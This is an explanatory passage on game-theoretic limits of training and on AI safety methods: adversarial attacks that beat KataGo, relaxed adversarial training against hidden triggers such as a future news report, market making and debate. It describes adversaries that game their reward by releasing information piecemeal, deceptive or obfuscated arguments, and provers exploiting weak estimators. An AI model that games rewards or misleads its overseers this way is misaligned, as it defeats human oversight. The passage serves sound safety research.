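L₁ = ¼(x⁴ + y⁴) − ½x² + xy
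L₂ = ¼(x⁴ + y⁴) − ½y² − xy

The players' own gradients, x³ − x + y and y³ − y − x, are both zero only at (0, 0). At that point, either player would do better by moving in either direction. With very small gradient steps, the players move away from the origin when their distance from it is below 1 and towards it when the distance is above √2. They end up circling between these distances forever. As in the quarter-turn example, no measure of progress can fall at every step.

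The players' losses in this example don't add up to zero, although the xy terms do. Letcher also constructs a fully zero-sum game in which a wide range of existing gradient methods almost surely stay bounded without converging, if their learning rates are small enough. Hsieh et al. (2021), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, find that many popular methods can be drawn, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to sets of points that contain no solution or stationary point.

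Even when a solution exists, finding it can take too long. A computer can quickly solve a zero-sum game given as a modest table of payoffs. But min-max problems include non-convex minimisation, which is hard in general, as the case where the maximising player has only one option. In 2021, Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate local solution to a min-max problem is PPAD-complete if constraints link the two players' choices.

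These theorems rule out a guarantee that covers all games, but training may still succeed in a particular game. Letcher leaves open whether the failures he describes occur in the large games that interest practitioners, such as training several reinforcement learning agents together.

### How exploitable are superhuman Go programs?

Go is a favourable test case because it is zero-sum and has exact rules. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium in Go. KataGo, the strongest public Go program in 2022, learned by self-play with a search and policy loop like AlphaGo Zero's. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close such training had come to producing an unexploitable player.

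Researchers froze the Go program KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network during its search but had no access to KataGo's weights. It played weaker versions of KataGo before stronger ones, because otherwise it would have lost almost every game at first.

The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training it took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to let a large ring of its stones be captured.

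| Adversary's strategy | Version of KataGo | Positions KataGo searched per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pass | Original | No search | 99.9% |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | No search | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Ring capture | With the passing rule | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Ring capture | Original | 10 million | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo searching 4,096 positions is much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by exploiting specific weaknesses rather than by playing good Go. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

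If both sides play each colour equally often, two perfect players would each win half their games. A win rate of 72 per cent against KataGo then means that it could lose at least 22 percentage points more often than a perfect player, even with an enormous search. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, but KataGo seldom faced an opponent that played badly in general but well against it.

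Later defences only partly worked. Wang and colleagues report that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained against their attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different network architecture. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood newly trained adversaries, most of which found new versions of the ring strategy. The experiments show that years of self-play, and further rounds of attack and defence, can leave a program far from equilibrium in a game with perfect scoring, though they don't prove that a robust Go program is impossible.

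### Relaxed adversarial training

Adversarial training needs inputs that make the model misbehave, but for some failures nobody can construct such an input. For example, a model might cause harm only after reading a genuine news report from next year. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary therefore only has to describe a type of input, and an overseer estimates how likely the model is to behave catastrophically on it. Hubinger describes a version for amplification in which the person the model assists is also the overseer, and training lowers both the imitation error and this person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

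The danger from a type of input depends on how likely it is to occur after deployment and how badly the model handles it. But the deployed model influences which inputs it receives, and the adversary's proposals during training help shape that model. Suppose the adversary describes an attack, and training teaches the model to resist it. Attackers then have less reason to try it, so the adversary stops proposing it. The model no longer trains against the attack and may become vulnerable again. Critics have asked whether such a process has any fixed point.

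The earlier results on single-number maps give a partial answer. If the adversary proposes the attack only when the risk is above some threshold, and always does so then, there may be no fixed point, as with the navigation app. If instead the share of its proposals devoted to the attack varies continuously with the risk, Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. This fixed point is unique if a larger share in one round always leads to a smaller share in the next. Full retraining may still alternate around it, but small steps converge to it.

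At that fixed point the attack still works some of the time, because the adversary would stop proposing it if it never worked. When many types of input interact, there may be more than one fixed point.

A designer can avoid the circularity by asking what would happen if training stopped and the current model were deployed immediately. This treats the model's effect on its future inputs as fixed, as a stop-gradient would. Alternatively, the overseer can inspect the model for a property that rules out the failure, such as myopia, without considering particular inputs.

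### Market making

Hubinger proposed another two-player method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). A model M predicts what a human H will believe about a question at the end of the procedure. An adversary then produces an argument meant to move H as far as possible from that prediction. M receives the argument and predicts again, and this repeats until M's predictions stop changing. For a yes-or-no question, M learns to match H's final probability, while the adversary is rewarded for the change in M's prediction at each step. After training, the designer discards the adversary and uses M to answer questions.

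The name comes from prediction markets. A trader who can influence an event profits by moving its probability away from the market price, so a stable price probably already reflects everything the trader could do. Similarly, if no argument can move M's prediction, M should be predicting what H would believe after hearing all the relevant arguments.

M's prediction affects which argument the adversary shows H, and therefore affects the belief that M is trained to predict. Suppose H has time for only one of two arguments, one that would leave H 80 per cent confident and an opposing one that would leave H 30 per cent confident. If M predicts 0.8, the adversary presents the opposing argument and H ends at 0.3. Once M has learned to predict 0.3, the adversary switches to the first argument and H ends at 0.8. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which M predicts 0.55 and the adversary picks each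 argument half the time. M's prediction then equals H's average final belief, although H never ends at 0.55. Commenters on the proposal raised this possibility in general terms.

If H always ends at 0.6 after hearing both arguments, in either order, M can predict 0.6 from the start and the adversary has nothing to gain. This is the sort of equilibrium Hubinger intends. However, the prediction would also be stable if H settled on a false belief, or if an argument persuaded H to stop reading.

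Hubinger allows the adversary to cite M's own answers to other questions, which helps with questions too large for H to check. Suppose H adds a long list of numbers by splitting it in half, as in amplification, and accepts no other kind of argument. Then the adversary has something to exploit unless M gets every sum right. But if H accepts other kinds of argument, errors can support each other. For example, M's wrong answer that 2 + 5 = 8 would justify its wrong answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa.

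The method also needs an adversary that considers only its reward for the current step, because otherwise it might release information in small pieces to get more reward over time. One commenter described a case where even the immediate reward causes problems. H has to estimate how many of a large number of coins landed heads, and can look at only one coin at a time. An adversary that fully discloses the coins gets no reward once M has learned to predict the total. If it instead reveals a random coin on some steps and nothing on others, M can't predict what estimate H will reach, so M's prediction keeps changing and the adversary keeps getting rewarded.

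Hubinger replied that he wants an adversary that takes M as given, without considering how its own policy affects what M learns. The distinction is the same as that between a stop-gradient and a full gradient. He acknowledged that suitable training would only avoid rewarding the wrong kind of adversary, and that it was unclear whether additional checks could rule one out. The commenter also pointed out that the procedure isn't strictly a two-player game, because the adversary ignores the future but its arguments change the situation it faces next. Theorems about zero-sum games therefore don't apply directly.

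In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tested the procedure by prompting the same language model in both roles, without training it or involving a human judge. Compared with the model's first answer, average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen3 models, depending on the test. For the GPT models, the change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. Gho and colleagues counted a prediction as stable if its last three values were within 0.2 of one another. They didn't test deceptive arguments. The results suggest that exchanging arguments can improve some models' answers, but they don't show where training would converge.

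### Debate

In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about a question and a human judge decides who wins. The game is zero-sum, and proponents hope that telling the truth is the best strategy. To handle long arguments, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the opponent chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until the dispute is simple enough for the judge.

This version has a weakness called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose a large number is the product of two primes. Both debaters can run a quick test showing that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime by dividing the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claiming that each contains no factor. The honest opponent knows that one of these claims is false but can only guess which.

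Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the opponent's task. A *prover* answers the question and splits the argument into subclaims, and its opponent, an *estimator*, assigns a probability to each. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim in the next round, and a human judges the last one. The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. In the example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably earn points from these estimates.

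The main guarantee concerns a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where one player, here the prover, commits to a strategy and the other then chooses a best reply. The order matters when players can't randomise freely. For example, if one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails and loses otherwise, whoever chooses second can always win. The estimator must choose second because Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct it for a particular prover, using gradient descent and the regret bound quoted earlier. Nobody could run this construction, since it requires the true answers, but it proves that a suitable estimator exists and bounds its size.

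The theorem's two main conditions are that the prover can answer all the subclaims correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100, because a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can make the proof certain to fail. The estimator can defeat such an argument even if the argument is correct. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the original theorem caused by a faulty definition of stability.

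When both conditions hold with high enough probability, the prover answers correctly more than 1 − 5ε of the time at every sufficiently accurate equilibrium. With five levels of subclaims and ρ = 4, an honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4⁶, or about 0.00024, so guaranteeing more than 95 per cent correct answers (ε = 0.01) requires training to come within about 0.0000024 of equilibrium. For these values, the bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of about 170 billion, though a practical estimator might be far smaller.

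The theorem describes the equilibrium but does not specify a training algorithm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against an estimator close to a best reply. They also suggest using the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has succeeded. But a prover can also get a high payoff by exploiting a badly trained estimator. To test for this, a designer could freeze the prover and train a new estimator against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.
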